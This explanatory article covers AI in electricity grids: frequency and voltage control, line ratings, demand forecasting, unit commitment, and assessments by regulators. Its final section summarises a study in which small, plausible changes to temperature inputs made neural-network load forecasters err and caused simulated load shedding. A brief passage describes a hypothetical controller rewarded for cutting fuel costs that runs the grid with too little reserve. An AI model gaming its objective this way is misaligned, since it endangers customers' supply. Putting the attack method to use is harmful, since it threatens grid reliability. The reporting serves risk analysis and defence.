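# Uses of AI in electricity generation, grid operation and customer services, and their safety risks

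## How electricity is supplied and where software controls it

Electricity companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, tune power plants, advise control room staff, switch equipment, find damaged lines in photographs, schedule the charging of customers' cars and answer questions about bills. Some of these programs only produce numbers or text for a person to read, while others control equipment directly. Whether a mistake could injure someone, ruin a transformer or black out a city depends on where the program is used in the power system and what other equipment would catch the mistake.

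### From power plant to customer

Power plants turn the energy of steam, gas, falling water, wind or sunlight into electricity. Transformers then raise the voltage, often to hundreds of thousands of volts, because carrying the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, so the lines lose less energy as heat. The transmission network carries this power across the country. At substations near towns, other transformers lower the voltage, and the distribution network of smaller lines and cables takes the power to streets and buildings. Rooftop solar panels and home batteries now also send power back into distribution networks, though engineers designed most of these networks to carry power only toward customers.

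Different organisations usually run these parts. Generating companies own the plants. A system operator directs the transmission network and balances supply and demand. In much of the United States, the system operator is a non-profit body that owns neither plants nor lines, such as the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). A distribution company maintains the local wires, and a retailer sells the energy and sends the bill. In some regions, a single utility still does all of this.

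Neighbouring networks join into larger ones. North America has four main "interconnections", and the conventional generators within each one turn in step. In Texas and Quebec, a single organisation, called a balancing authority, matches supply to demand for the whole interconnection. The Eastern and Western interconnections have many balancing authorities, and separate reliability coordinators monitor the wider area.

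### Why supply must match demand

The wires store almost no energy, so plants and batteries must supply what customers use at the moment they use it. Grid frequency shows whether supply matches use. It is the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, normally 60 in North America (60 hertz, or Hz) and 50 in Europe, and it depends on how fast the generators spin. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent, describes an interconnection as one large machine whose speed is the frequency (*Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document*, 2021). When customers draw more than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of the generators' spinning rotors, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls across the interconnection. When the plants supply more than customers draw, the rotors speed up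 and the frequency rises.

How fast the frequency first falls after a sudden loss of generation follows approximately from

$$\text{rate of fall} = \frac{\Delta P \times f_0}{2 \times H \times S}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the lost power in megawatts (MW), $f_0$ is the nominal frequency in hertz, $S$ is the size of the system, meaning the total rated capacity of the generators still turning, and $H$ is the inertia constant: the number of seconds for which those generators could deliver their rated output from the energy of their rotation alone. Typical plants have constants of 2 to 7 seconds. The 2 in the formula is there because rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so giving up 2% of the energy costs only about 1% of the speed.

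*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) calculates how fast frequency falls when one of thirty 1,000 MW generators serving 30,000 MW of demand fails. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the rate is (1,000 × 60) / (2 × 4 × 29,000), or about 0.26 Hz per second. In most of the United States, relays start to disconnect customers automatically at 59.5 Hz, which leaves about two seconds to fix the shortage. Customers' motors draw less power as they slow, which adds roughly 0.4 seconds. The total time available falls to about one second for a loss of 2,000 MW and rises to more than six seconds for a loss of 500 MW.

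Nobody can read an alarm, think and press a button in those two seconds, which is a large part of why engineers automated the grid the way they did.

Most wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current without a heavy rotor turning in step with the grid. Inverters do not inherently add inertia, but they can react many times faster than a steam valve, and Denholm and colleagues conclude that this lowers the amount of inertia the grid needs. An inverter's response depends on its settings and software, while a rotor releases its energy regardless of any programming.

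### Voltage, and the rule of surviving one loss

Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnection, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, differs from place to place, and operators have to manage it locally. They do this largely by adjusting reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without delivering net energy. Voltage that is too low can stall motors and overload lines. Protective devices disconnect equipment when voltage is too high, to prevent damage to insulation.

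The blackout of continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a voltage failure. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes it to oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differing practices in voltage regulation, and rapid disconnections of generators. The first big loss of the final sequence, 355 MW around Granada, came at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 MW disconnected across several provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further, which caused more disconnections. Automatic load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, did operate, but it is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and removing load tends to raise voltage further. ENTSO-E does not list AI among the causes, and ordinary protective devices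 disconnected the generators.

Operators guard against sudden losses by following the N-1 rule, where N is the number of elements in service. The system must be able to lose any one large generator, line or transformer and keep everything else within its limits. Operators therefore hold enough reserve to replace the largest single source of supply, and load each line lightly enough that it can take over the flow of a neighbour that fails. After a loss, they rearrange the system so that it could survive the next one. According to NERC, generator losses happen daily. The rule offers much less protection when many elements fail together, as they did in Spain. This limit matters for software that runs in identical copies on thousands of devices, because a single fault could affect them all at once.

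### Layers of control

Several layers of control keep the grid inside these limits, and they differ mainly in speed.

| Typical time | What acts | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to about a second | Protection relays detect faults and open circuit breakers; under-frequency relays shed load | Engineers choose the settings in advance |
| Seconds | Governors and inverter controls change the output of plants | Engineers choose the settings in advance |
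| Seconds to about ten minutes | Automatic generation control sends new output targets to plants | Operators supervise and can override |
| Minutes to hours | Operators call on reserves, redirect flows or order load shedding | Operators decide, with advice from software |
| Hours to days | Scheduling software works out which plants should run | Staff set the inputs and check the results |

A governor works like a car's cruise control. It measures its generator's speed and opens or closes the valve that feeds the turbine. At a typical setting, a 3 Hz fall in frequency would raise output by the plant's full capacity, so a 0.1 Hz fall raises output by about 3% of capacity. Early governors were purely mechanical. Two weights spun on a shaft, and when the shaft slowed, they sank inward and pulled a lever that let in more steam.

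Governors stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 Hz. Automatic generation control does that from the control room. Every few seconds, it compares the power flowing into or out of an area with the planned flow, corrects for the frequency, and uses arithmetic with fixed coefficients to calculate how far the area is out of balance. NERC gives the example of an area that has arranged to buy 300 MW while its meters show 310 MW coming in, at a frequency of 60.01 Hz. Because the frequency is slightly high, the area is expected to help lower it by drawing 5 MW more than planned. That accounts for half of the extra 10 MW, and the software can remove the remaining 5 MW error by signalling plants to produce more.

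For the first seconds of a disturbance, and for much of the next few minutes, the grid acts without human approval and without AI, as it has for generations. The absence of a person therefore does not by itself make a use of AI dangerous or new. But machine learning makes the behaviour harder for engineers to know in advance. A relay set to trip at 59.5 Hz will do so unless it is broken, and a technician can test that on a bench. No one can get a similar guarantee by inspecting the millions of fitted numbers inside a large trained model.

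### The computers that touch equipment

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or directly control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of offices and business systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) attributes many of the differences between them to the direct effect that logic running in OT has on the physical world. The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as steam pressure; a controller compares the measurement with a target; and an actuator, such as a valve or breaker, makes any change needed. In a closed loop, the result feeds back into the next measurement and the cycle runs on its own. In manual mode, people do all the controlling.

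A power plant usually has a distributed control system, which coordinates many such loops on one site. A grid spreads over too large an area for that, so its operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which gathers measurements from remote substations and sends commands back. The control room also has an energy management system, which works on top of SCADA. This software estimates the state of the whole network from incomplete and slightly inconsistent measurements, simulates possible failures to check the N-1 rule, and runs automatic generation control.

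These systems depend on each other. NIST describes how a single broken microwave link could lead to a wide blackout. The control centre can no longer monitor part of the grid, and as a result a large generating unit goes offline. A substation then loses power, and the imbalance spreads across the grid, causing a blackout that also stops water treatment and oil refining.

Security engineers often sort this equipment by the Purdue model, whose levels run from field devices at level 0 to company-wide business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, places typical uses of AI at these levels. The electricity examples below illustrate each level.

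| Level | Example in electricity | Typical role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Current sensor, circuit breaker | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Turbine controller, remote terminal unit in a substation | Small ready-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, a plant's operator screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
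| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of a plant's past measurements | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, customer service, work planning | Language models, AI agents, analysis of data exported from OT |

CISA notes that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Programs at high levels can still cause harm. A billing system can cut off a household's electricity by sending a command to its smart meter, and a manufacturer's cloud service can control home batteries over the internet, bypassing the utility's levels entirely.

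### Kinds of automation and AI

Companies may use "AI" in their announcements to mean very different things. Conventional automation follows rules written by an engineer, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds a set value for a set time. Statistical models estimate a simple relationship from data. For example, a utility might predict tomorrow's demand from temperature, day of the week and hour, using a few coefficients that an analyst can inspect individually.

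Like statistics, machine learning fits a model to data, but it allows far more complicated relationships, and there is no sharp border between the two. It is the kind of AI that has been used longest in grid operations. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes its use in forecasting and in software that gives operators real-time recommendations, so that they can respond faster when demand or generation changes.

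Large language models (LLMs) learn from text and answer in ordinary language. They might find the right passage in a long set of switching procedures, or tell a customer why a bill went up. CISA points out that engineers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same question can produce different answers. This variation is tolerable when an LLM answers questions about tariffs, but it would be unacceptable if an LLM controlled a relay.

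An AI agent takes actions through software tools as well as giving answers. At a utility, it might read an inspection report, open a repair order and reserve a crew. If the company also gave it a login to SCADA, the same agent could open a breaker, without any change to the underlying model.

CISA adopts a broad legal definition of AI, and its guidance counts even rule-based control logic as AI that does not use machine learning. The guidance concentrates on machine learning, LLMs and agents, because connecting those to OT raises harder problems. This narrower boundary is more useful. If every relay counted as AI, the term would not distinguish newer systems from the automation that has run the grid for most of a century.

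### Safety, security and reliability

Safety, security and reliability have different meanings in the electricity industry. Safety, in a NIST definition that CISA quotes, is "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Security means protecting information and systems from people who have no right to read, change or block them. Reliability means that customers get electricity of the proper frequency and voltage when they want it.

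The aims can conflict. Suppose a storm brings a live line down across a road. A relay that cuts the power protects anyone nearby but reduces reliability by leaving a few thousand homes without electricity. Switching the line back on too early restores supply but endangers people near it. If an intruder has secretly altered the relay's settings, security has already failed, even though nothing will happen until the next storm. A program that misreads a sensor and recommends restoring the line can cause a death with no intruder involved.

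A large enough outage is a safety failure as well as a reliability failure, because some people depend on ventilators at home, and traffic signals and water pumps stop working.

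## What makes a use of AI a safety risk

It is hard to tell from an AI application's name how dangerous it is. "Predictive maintenance" can mean a monthly list that a planner reads or a signal that shuts down a turbine. Five questions better distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones.

1. What physical change can the output cause? The way to find out is to follow the output until it reaches a breaker, a valve, a repair crew or a customer's meter, and then consider the worst change it could make there.
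2. Does a person approve it? Approval counts only if that person has the information and the authority to refuse.
3. Is there time to notice and correct an error? A wrong maintenance date may leave weeks, while a wrong command to a breaker leaves no time at all.
4. Does an independent safeguard remain? This means a protection that still works when the AI, its data or its computer fails. A second program that reads the same faulty sensor does not qualify.
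5. How many sites depend on the same model? The N-1 rule gives little protection against a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misdirects many devices at once.

A use of AI is dangerous when the answers to several of these questions are bad together. The answers can't be added up into a score, and one bad answer doesn't necessarily make a system dangerous. Protection relays, for example, act too fast for anyone to approve or correct what they do, but they make the grid much safer because engineers can test them and install backup relays behind them.

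### Advice, control and the type of algorithm

In an advisory use, a person decides whether to act on the AI's output, while in a closed-loop use, the output changes equipment without a person approving each action. Engineers also distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it. The difference matters most when the person is busy with another alarm and does nothing, because the AI's proposed action then goes ahead unless it needed approval.

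CISA separates passive AI, whose recommendations staff can put through their usual process for approving changes, from active AI, which directly influences control. It warns that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them, and its voluntary guidance advises companies to limit active AI control when no human is in the loop.

None of the five questions concerns the type of algorithm, because the harm from an error depends on where the output goes. A formula with three coefficients could black out a region if its output opened breakers, while even the largest language model can do little damage by drafting the minutes of a planning meeting. The type of algorithm does affect how often errors occur and how well engineers can predict them. CISA writes that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false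 answers.

A program's Purdue level in CISA's table is only a first indication of the physical change the program could cause. The level describes where the program runs, but the program's output can affect systems well beyond that level.

### One model in three positions

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022) defines a line's rating as the most power it can transfer within its technical limits. For many lines the limit is heat. The standard calculation, IEEE 738, finds the current at which heating and cooling balance when the conductor is at its highest permitted temperature:

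$$I = \sqrt{\frac{q_c + q_r - q_s}{R}}$$

Here, for each metre of conductor, $q_c$ is the heat that moving air removes, $q_r$ is the heat the conductor radiates, $q_s$ is the heat it absorbs from the sun, and $R$ is its electrical resistance.

Wind matters most and is the hardest factor to determine. Traditional "static" ratings avoid this difficulty by always assuming bad conditions. According to Bare (2026), of the sensor maker Ampacimon, they typically assume a wind of 0.6 metres per second, strong sun and a high air temperature for the season. Dynamic line rating instead uses estimates of the actual weather, and machine learning can estimate the wind at each span, the stretch of line between two towers.

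For a common aluminium and steel conductor, 28 mm thick and with a limit of 100°C, the formula gives a rating of about 1,025 amperes on a sunny day at 40°C with wind blowing across the line at 0.6 metres per second. If a model wrongly estimates the wind at 1.2 metres per second, the rating comes out at about 1,195 amperes, or 17% too high. A line carrying that current in the real wind would settle near 119°C. Starting from 100°C, the conductor would warm by less than 2°C in the first minute and take about half an hour to cover most of the rise.

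Hot metal expands, so the line hangs lower, in this case by a few tens of centimetres on a 300-metre span. If it comes too close to a tree or a tall vehicle, current jumps across the gap. This flashover can kill someone nearby or set dry vegetation alight. Prolonged overheating also weakens aluminium permanently. In August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while carrying less than their rated current, and the blackout that followed cut off power to about 50 million people. A correct rating therefore does not guarantee safety, but a rating that is too high reduces the clearance between the line and the trees.

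Suppose first that the model's output is used only in a planning report. Because of the overestimate, a planner might think the line has spare capacity and approve a new wind farm or postpone an upgrade. Nothing on the grid changes that day, and other engineers have months to find the mistake. The control room also still enforces its own limits. The mistake would probably waste money or result in a line that turns out to be too weak a few years later.

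Now the model advises an operator, whose screen shows a limit of 1,195 amperes. On most days the error has no effect, because the N-1 rule leaves spare capacity on the line. It matters when a neighbouring line fails and the current rises to, say, 1,150 amperes. The operator would normally reduce the flow, but the control-room software compares the current with the wrong limit and raises no alarm. The operator has perhaps half an hour to act, but will do so only if something else reveals the error, such as a sensor on the line or the memory that this valley is always sheltered.

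When the model sets the limit automatically and gets it wrong, scheduling software can load the line up to that limit without anyone checking the number. A person monitoring the system would see nothing unusual on the screen. The physics is the same as when the model advised an operator, but now no operator is there to remember the sheltered valley, and the same software may be updating the limits of hundreds of other lines every hour.

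| | Planning report | Advice to an operator | Automatic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical change from an overestimate | None directly | Operator may leave the line too hot | Software may load the line until it is too hot |
| Approval | Planners review the report | Operator decides each time | Nobody approves each update |
| Time to correct | Months | About half an hour, if something reveals the error | The same, but perhaps nobody is looking |
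| Independent safeguard | The control room's own limits | Line sensors and trimmed trees | The same, plus a fixed ceiling if engineers add one |
| Sites affected | Lines in the study | Lines the operator manages | Every line the model rates |

Protection relays do not stop this kind of overheating. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) requires companies to set relays so that they detect every fault but do not limit how much power a line can carry. Under one of the standard's criteria, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, so a line at 117% stays connected. The relay disconnects the line only after the flashover. This shortens the arc but may be too late to prevent a fire.

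A sensor that measures sag or temperature is better protection if its reading reaches the control room without passing through the model. Engineers can also set a fixed limit on how far the model may raise a rating above the static one. Most equipment can carry extra current briefly without damage, as FERC notes, and companies calculate separate emergency ratings for this. Emergency ratings give no protection if they depend on the same wind estimate.

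### How often such a model is wrong

Bare trained a neural network on a year of wind measurements from one span, then used it to estimate the wind at other spans during the following year. The estimates were meant to be cautious, exceeding the true wind only 2% of the time. On a parallel span hanging from the same towers, they exceeded it 1.2% of the time. In open country about 10 km away the figure was 3.5%, and at nearly 16 km it was 8.4%. For a span in a forest corridor 18 km away, the estimates were too high 23.9% of the time, sometimes by well over 1 metre per second, which is more than enough to produce the overheating in the example.

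Bare advises against using the method in places like the forest corridor, so the 23.9% shows what misuse would do, not how the method normally performs. But the forest estimates carried the same nominal 2% as the good ones, so a user who did not know about the trees would have had no reason to trust them less.

Ampacimon sells line sensors, and Bare concludes that local measurements are essential. Manninen, Lippus and Rute (2024), in *Dynamic Line Rating using Hyper-local Weather Predictions*, argue for machine learning with detailed weather forecasts because companies cannot practically put a sensor on every span. They add that sensors may predict ratings poorly when the weather changes fast. Two of the three worked for the company Grid Oracle, so commercial interests may influence both sides. They disagree about what the model needs as input, but even if forecasts alone are accurate enough,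 a few sensors outside the model would be worth having to check it.

Finland already uses such a system on a national scale. Fingrid, the country's transmission operator, uses a machine learning model to rate its 400,000-volt lines, and planned to start using the results on 22 April 2026 for the main transmission limits it submits to the day-ahead electricity market. Gridraven supplies the model, which, according to Latitude Media, works without sensors along the lines. *Fingrid deploys Gridraven DLR solution across transmission grid* (Latief, 2025) describes a first contract for 700 km of line, with an option to extend it to 5,500 km.

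This use falls between advice and automatic control. Market software schedules power up to the limit a day ahead, which gives control-room staff hours to change the plan. The greater concern is that if the model overestimated wind in forests, it could do so on many lines during the same calm evening.

### Official assessments

On 29 April 2024 the US Department of Energy published a summary of its first assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure. DOE (2024) sorted applications into ten groups and risks into four categories: unintentional failures of AI, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. Grouping uses by application makes a helpful inventory, but it cannot show how dangerous each use is, because the same application, such as line rating, can be used in a planning report or to set a line's limit.

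The Department divided unintentional failures into bias, extrapolation and misalignment. Bias comes from data that represent some conditions better than others. A fault detector trained mainly on new city substations might miss faults in old rural ones. Extrapolation means using a model outside the conditions covered by its training data, as when a demand forecast built on mild winters is used during a record freeze, or when Bare's model estimated wind in the forest. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goal engineers gave the system and what they wanted. A controller rewarded only for cutting fuel costs might learn to run the grid with too little reserve.

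That assessment is now mainly of historical interest. An October 2023 executive order gave federal agencies 90 days to assess AI risks in every critical infrastructure sector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed all 17 resulting assessments, including the one for energy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that none measured both how likely a harm was and how large it would be. The Department had promised an update by the end of 2024 but does not appear to have published one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

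Later federal work relevant to electricity concentrates on security. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes a programme to defend energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, to use AI in that defence, and to protect energy companies' own AI from attack. DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announces Mjölnir, a platform where utilities and suppliers can upload models and see how they behave under attack. A line-rating model could perform well in those tests and still overestimate the wind in a forest when it is not under attack. CISA's December 2025 guidance covers ordinary failures, such as models that grow less accurate as conditions change and false alarms that distract operators. But it applies to critical infrastructure in general and does not estimate how often such failures cause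 harm.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Some uses of AI are described as advisory but work as control in practice. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's demand, and scheduling software uses the forecast to decide which power plants should start. Staff can check the forecast, but on most days nobody does, so it is in effect part of a closed loop without human approval. The loop is slow enough that operators can see actual demand drifting away from the forecast hours before a shortage, and reserves cover moderate errors. The lack of approval would be much more serious if the same forecast controlled equipment within seconds.

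An advisory tool that operators always obey is harder to judge. They may have stopped checking its recommendations, or the tool may always have been right. If it makes 20 recommendations a shift and one in a thousand is wrong, an operator will see an error about once in 50 shifts, which is too rare to stay alert for. A company can test whether operators are checking by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator training and counting how many they reject. If they accept nearly all of them, the company should treat the tool as closed-loop, even if the manual calls it advisory. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as temperature sensors and voltage readings, and warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills they need when it fails.

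A billing system that is allowed to disconnect smart meters can leave a household without heating in winter, even though the system runs in an office. If it disconnects people without human approval, the customer who loses power may be the first to notice a mistake. A rule that blocks disconnection for registered medical customers is an independent safeguard only if it runs outside the billing system and does not rely on the same customer records. An error in the program that processes every account could disconnect thousands of households overnight, rather than the one household harmed by an error in a single account.

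### The risk of doing without AI

Refusing to use AI can also be unsafe, because the methods it would replace also fail. Static line ratings are usually too low, but FERC notes that they become too high when the air is hotter than engineers assumed, creating "potential reliability and safety problems". In the earlier example, a day at 45°C lowers the true rating from about 1,025 to about 975 amperes, while the static rating does not change. A heatwave can cause this error on every line in a region at once, so common-cause failures can also occur without AI.

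Much of that problem can be solved more simply, without a new machine learning model. For near-term use of transmission lines, FERC requires companies to adjust ratings at least hourly for forecast air temperature and for the absence of sun at night, which takes a weather forecast and arithmetic. FERC declined to require dynamic ratings that also account for wind.

A comparison of error rates can also make the AI look safer than it is. Static ratings are too low most of the time, so lines usually have spare capacity, which protects against other mistakes, such as failing to trim a tree. An accurate model lets operators use that capacity. The model could be wrong less often than the static rating and still cause more overheating, because lines would be running closer to their limits when it was wrong. But during an emergency, the extra capacity could keep a city supplied. The useful comparison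 is between the AI and the best simpler method, at the loads the line would carry under each. CISA likewise advises companies to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they turn to AI.

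## Forecasting and scheduling

A large coal or gas-fired steam plant can take many hours to heat up, so a system operator must decide today which plants will be ready tomorrow morning. That decision depends on forecasts of how much electricity customers will use and how much wind and sunshine there will be.

### Predicting demand, wind and sun

A demand model learns from past records, usually of temperature, hour, day, holidays and recent demand. Temperature matters a great deal, and the curve of demand against temperature is roughly U-shaped because people run heaters in the cold and air conditioners in the heat. In a regression, an analyst chooses the form of that curve and fits its coefficients to the data. A neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of simple calculations with fitted weights, can learn the shape from the data. It can also pick up subtler patterns, such as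 higher demand on the third hot day in a row because buildings have stored heat. But in record cold, which is outside its training data, the network's curve may take a shape that no analyst would have chosen.

Wind is harder to predict because the power in moving air grows with the cube of its speed. Over much of a turbine's range, a 10% error in wind speed causes an error of about 33% in power. Solar output depends on clouds and on snow or dust on the panels. Operators subtract the wind and solar forecasts from the demand forecast to get the net load, which other plants and batteries must supply. The errors in these forecasts can add up, for example on a cold, still evening when demand is higher than expected and wind output is lower.

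### Choosing which plants run

Unit commitment is the choice of which plants to start and stop, usually made a day ahead for each hour. Dispatch then sets how much each running plant produces, and operators repeat it every few minutes as actual demand becomes known. In simplified form, unit commitment finds the schedule with the lowest total running and start-up cost that meets these conditions in every hour $t$:

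$$\sum_g p_{g,t} = \hat{L}_t, \qquad u_{g,t}\,p_g^{\min} \le p_{g,t} \le u_{g,t}\,p_g^{\max}, \qquad \sum_g u_{g,t}\,p_g^{\max} \ge \hat{L}_t + R_t$$

Here $\hat{L}_t$ is the forecast net load, $p_{g,t}$ is the output of plant $g$, and $u_{g,t}$ is 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off. The first condition makes supply equal the forecast. The second keeps each running plant between its minimum and maximum output. The third keeps $R_t$ of operating reserve, which is generation or flexible demand held ready for forecast errors and sudden losses. Real schedules must also stay within limits on how fast plants can change output and how much power each line can carry.

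The on-off choices make this calculation hard. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid across 15 US states and Manitoba. E&E News' *Wanted superhuman AI to master a greener grid* reports 6,726 generating plants in MISO's region and roughly 15,000 network restrictions in its day-ahead market. The number of possible on-off combinations for a single hour has more than 2,000 digits. Conventional optimisation software makes the problem manageable by ruling out huge groups of combinations at once.

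A forecast is an estimate that can turn out to be right or wrong. Optimisation software takes the forecast as given and looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies the listed conditions. If the forecast is 3,000 MW too low, the software will produce a schedule that suits the forecast conditions rather than the actual ones.

Engineers can also train a model on thousands of solved schedules so that it predicts the optimiser's answer without doing the full calculation. This saves time, but the predicted schedule may break a condition, for example by overloading a line. It is much safer to have the model supply a starting point and let conventional software complete the schedule. A bad starting point then slows the calculation, but the final schedule still meets every listed condition. Checking a schedule against those conditions takes far less computing than finding the best one, so there is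 little reason to skip the check even when a learned model produces the whole schedule.

E&E News describes software from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that sharply speeds up MISO's choice of which power plants to run. In 2025, ERCOT listed speeding up calculations with machine learning only as a potential use. ERCOT's calculation of power flows that would survive a failure is so slow that staff have to limit how many cases they study in real time. A faster method could let them study more.

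### What system operators use

Since 2013, MISO has used regression and neural networks to forecast demand. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, blends the results of several models, and its operators adjust the blend.

ERCOT's 2025 account describes forecasts of two newer quantities, the energy held in batteries and the power that large flexible customers will draw. The software averages forecasts from seven kinds of model, most of them built from decision trees. A separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather conditions. ERCOT forecasts two hours, a day and a week ahead, and updates the forecasts hourly. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, but it can't remove an error they all get from the same weather forecast.

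Six other operators, from Australia, Denmark, Ireland, Great Britain, California and Texas, exchanged information in September 2024. Most were exploring machine learning to forecast generation and set reserves, according to the Australian Energy Market Operator's *AI in Power Systems*.

### Savings at Santee Cooper and NextEra

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, announced in September 2026 that it was adopting Google's WeatherNext 2. Traditional weather models simulate the physics of the atmosphere, while WeatherNext 2 was trained on past weather data. Google Cloud (2026) reports that it can generate hundreds of scenarios for up to 15 days ahead in under a minute. If the scenarios varied widely, operators would know that the next day's weather was hard to predict.

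In Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (2026), Tami Wilson, Santee Cooper's chief financial officer, explains why the utility is turning to AI forecasts. A one-degree error in the temperature forecast can change the power the utility needs by about 100 MW, and on a freezing day the emergency purchase can cost up to $100,000 an hour, or about $1,000 per megawatt-hour. Smith's *Resilient, Reliable, Ready* (2026) gives a savings target of up to $3 million a year, which equals the cost of about 30 such hours. This is the expected saving compared with using the utility's traditional weather forecasts, and nobody has measured it yet.

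Raiford Smith, who wrote that page and leads Google Cloud's energy business, also told reporters that physics-based forecasts do "a pretty good job" 24 to 48 hours ahead. Most unit commitment happens within that period. By this account, the larger benefit should come in decisions made several days ahead, such as buying fuel or postponing maintenance.

NextEra Energy, a large US power company, says a tool for dispatch and for scheduling plant outages saved customers more than $20 million this year (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). The company made the estimate itself and presented it at a briefing hosted by Google Cloud, its supplier. Any such figure compares the actual cost with what the old method would have cost, so it depends on how the company estimates the latter. It also doesn't show whether the grid became more reliable, because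 a company can save money either by wasting less fuel or by keeping fewer plants ready.

### How an average hides a dangerous day

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{A_t - F_t}{A_t}\right|$$

where $A_t$ is actual demand and $F_t$ is the forecast. If a model misses by 2% on 364 days and by 5% on one, its MAPE for the year is 2.008%. A new model that misses by 1.8% on ordinary days and by 8% on the worst day has a MAPE of about 1.82%, so it looks better and is more dangerous. MAPE also treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, although the first mainly wastes fuel and the second can leave customers without power.

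In a hypothetical system, actual demand reaches 60,000 MW, the operator holds 2,500 MW of reserve, and the forecast is too low on both an ordinary day and a day of extreme cold.

| | Usual 2% error | 5% error in extreme cold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 58,800 MW | 57,000 MW |
| Actual demand | 60,000 MW | 60,000 MW |
| Shortage before reserves | 1,200 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Reserve | 2,500 MW | 2,500 MW |
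| Result | 1,300 MW of reserve left | 500 MW short |

The reserve is more than twice the usual forecast error, but it is too small for the cold day. As demand climbs past the forecast that morning, operators start any spare gas turbines that can run within the hour. If none are left, they ask neighbouring systems for emergency imports. Suppose they get only 200 MW, because the cold has raised demand there too. Factories with contracts to reduce their use on request cut another 150 MW. Operators must shed the remaining 150 MW of load, which would disconnect roughly 50,000 homes using 3 kW each. They usually rotate such cuts between districts so that no home is without power for long.

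This version is optimistic because it uses the whole reserve to cover the forecast error. If a large plant then failed, no reserve would be left to replace it. An operator who kept 1,000 MW for such a loss would have to find 1,500 MW elsewhere. Waiting too long would be worse, because frequency would fall until relays automatically disconnected customers.

Operators also need to choose what to disconnect. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered load shedding in an area where 16 lines or other transmission elements were out of service. Its usual tools handle one possible failure and one overload at a time, but this emergency involved ten possible failures and several overloads. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, tested after the storm, that calculates the smallest load cut needed and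 uses machine learning to suggest which local lines to switch off. PJM staff concluded that an operator would still have to check the plan before sending it to a transmission company.

Extreme cold can also disable power plants. In February 2021 it froze plants and gas equipment across Texas, and ERCOT ordered up to 20,000 MW of load shedding. More than 200 people died in the storm and outages. Failed plants and gas supplies caused most of the power shortage, so a perfect demand forecast would not have prevented it. Forecast errors are most dangerous on such days, when the reserves meant to cover them are already in use.

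### Attacks through the weather forecast

Attackers can also corrupt forecasts. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied how much damage an attacker could do by changing only the temperatures fed to a demand model. They trained three neural networks on Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and weather forecasts for major cities. On unaltered test data, the networks had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 1.5% to 1.7%.

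The simulated attacker did not know the fitted weights. In one version, the attacker trained a substitute network on the same historical data and looked for temperature changes that distorted its forecast, expecting them to distort the real network's forecast too. In the other, the attacker repeatedly sent the real network slightly altered temperatures and observed which way its forecast moved. When the attacker altered temperatures by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C), MAPE rose to between 9% and 13%. Changes of at most 1°F shifted one network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours. The altered temperature curves still looked plausible.

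Chen and colleagues then passed the lowered forecasts to a simulated operator with seven generators. Over ten weeks, the operator had to shed load on 27% of days in the first version of the attack and 31% in the second. In one example, the false forecast led it to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and midday demand exceeded the forecast by over 1,000 MW.

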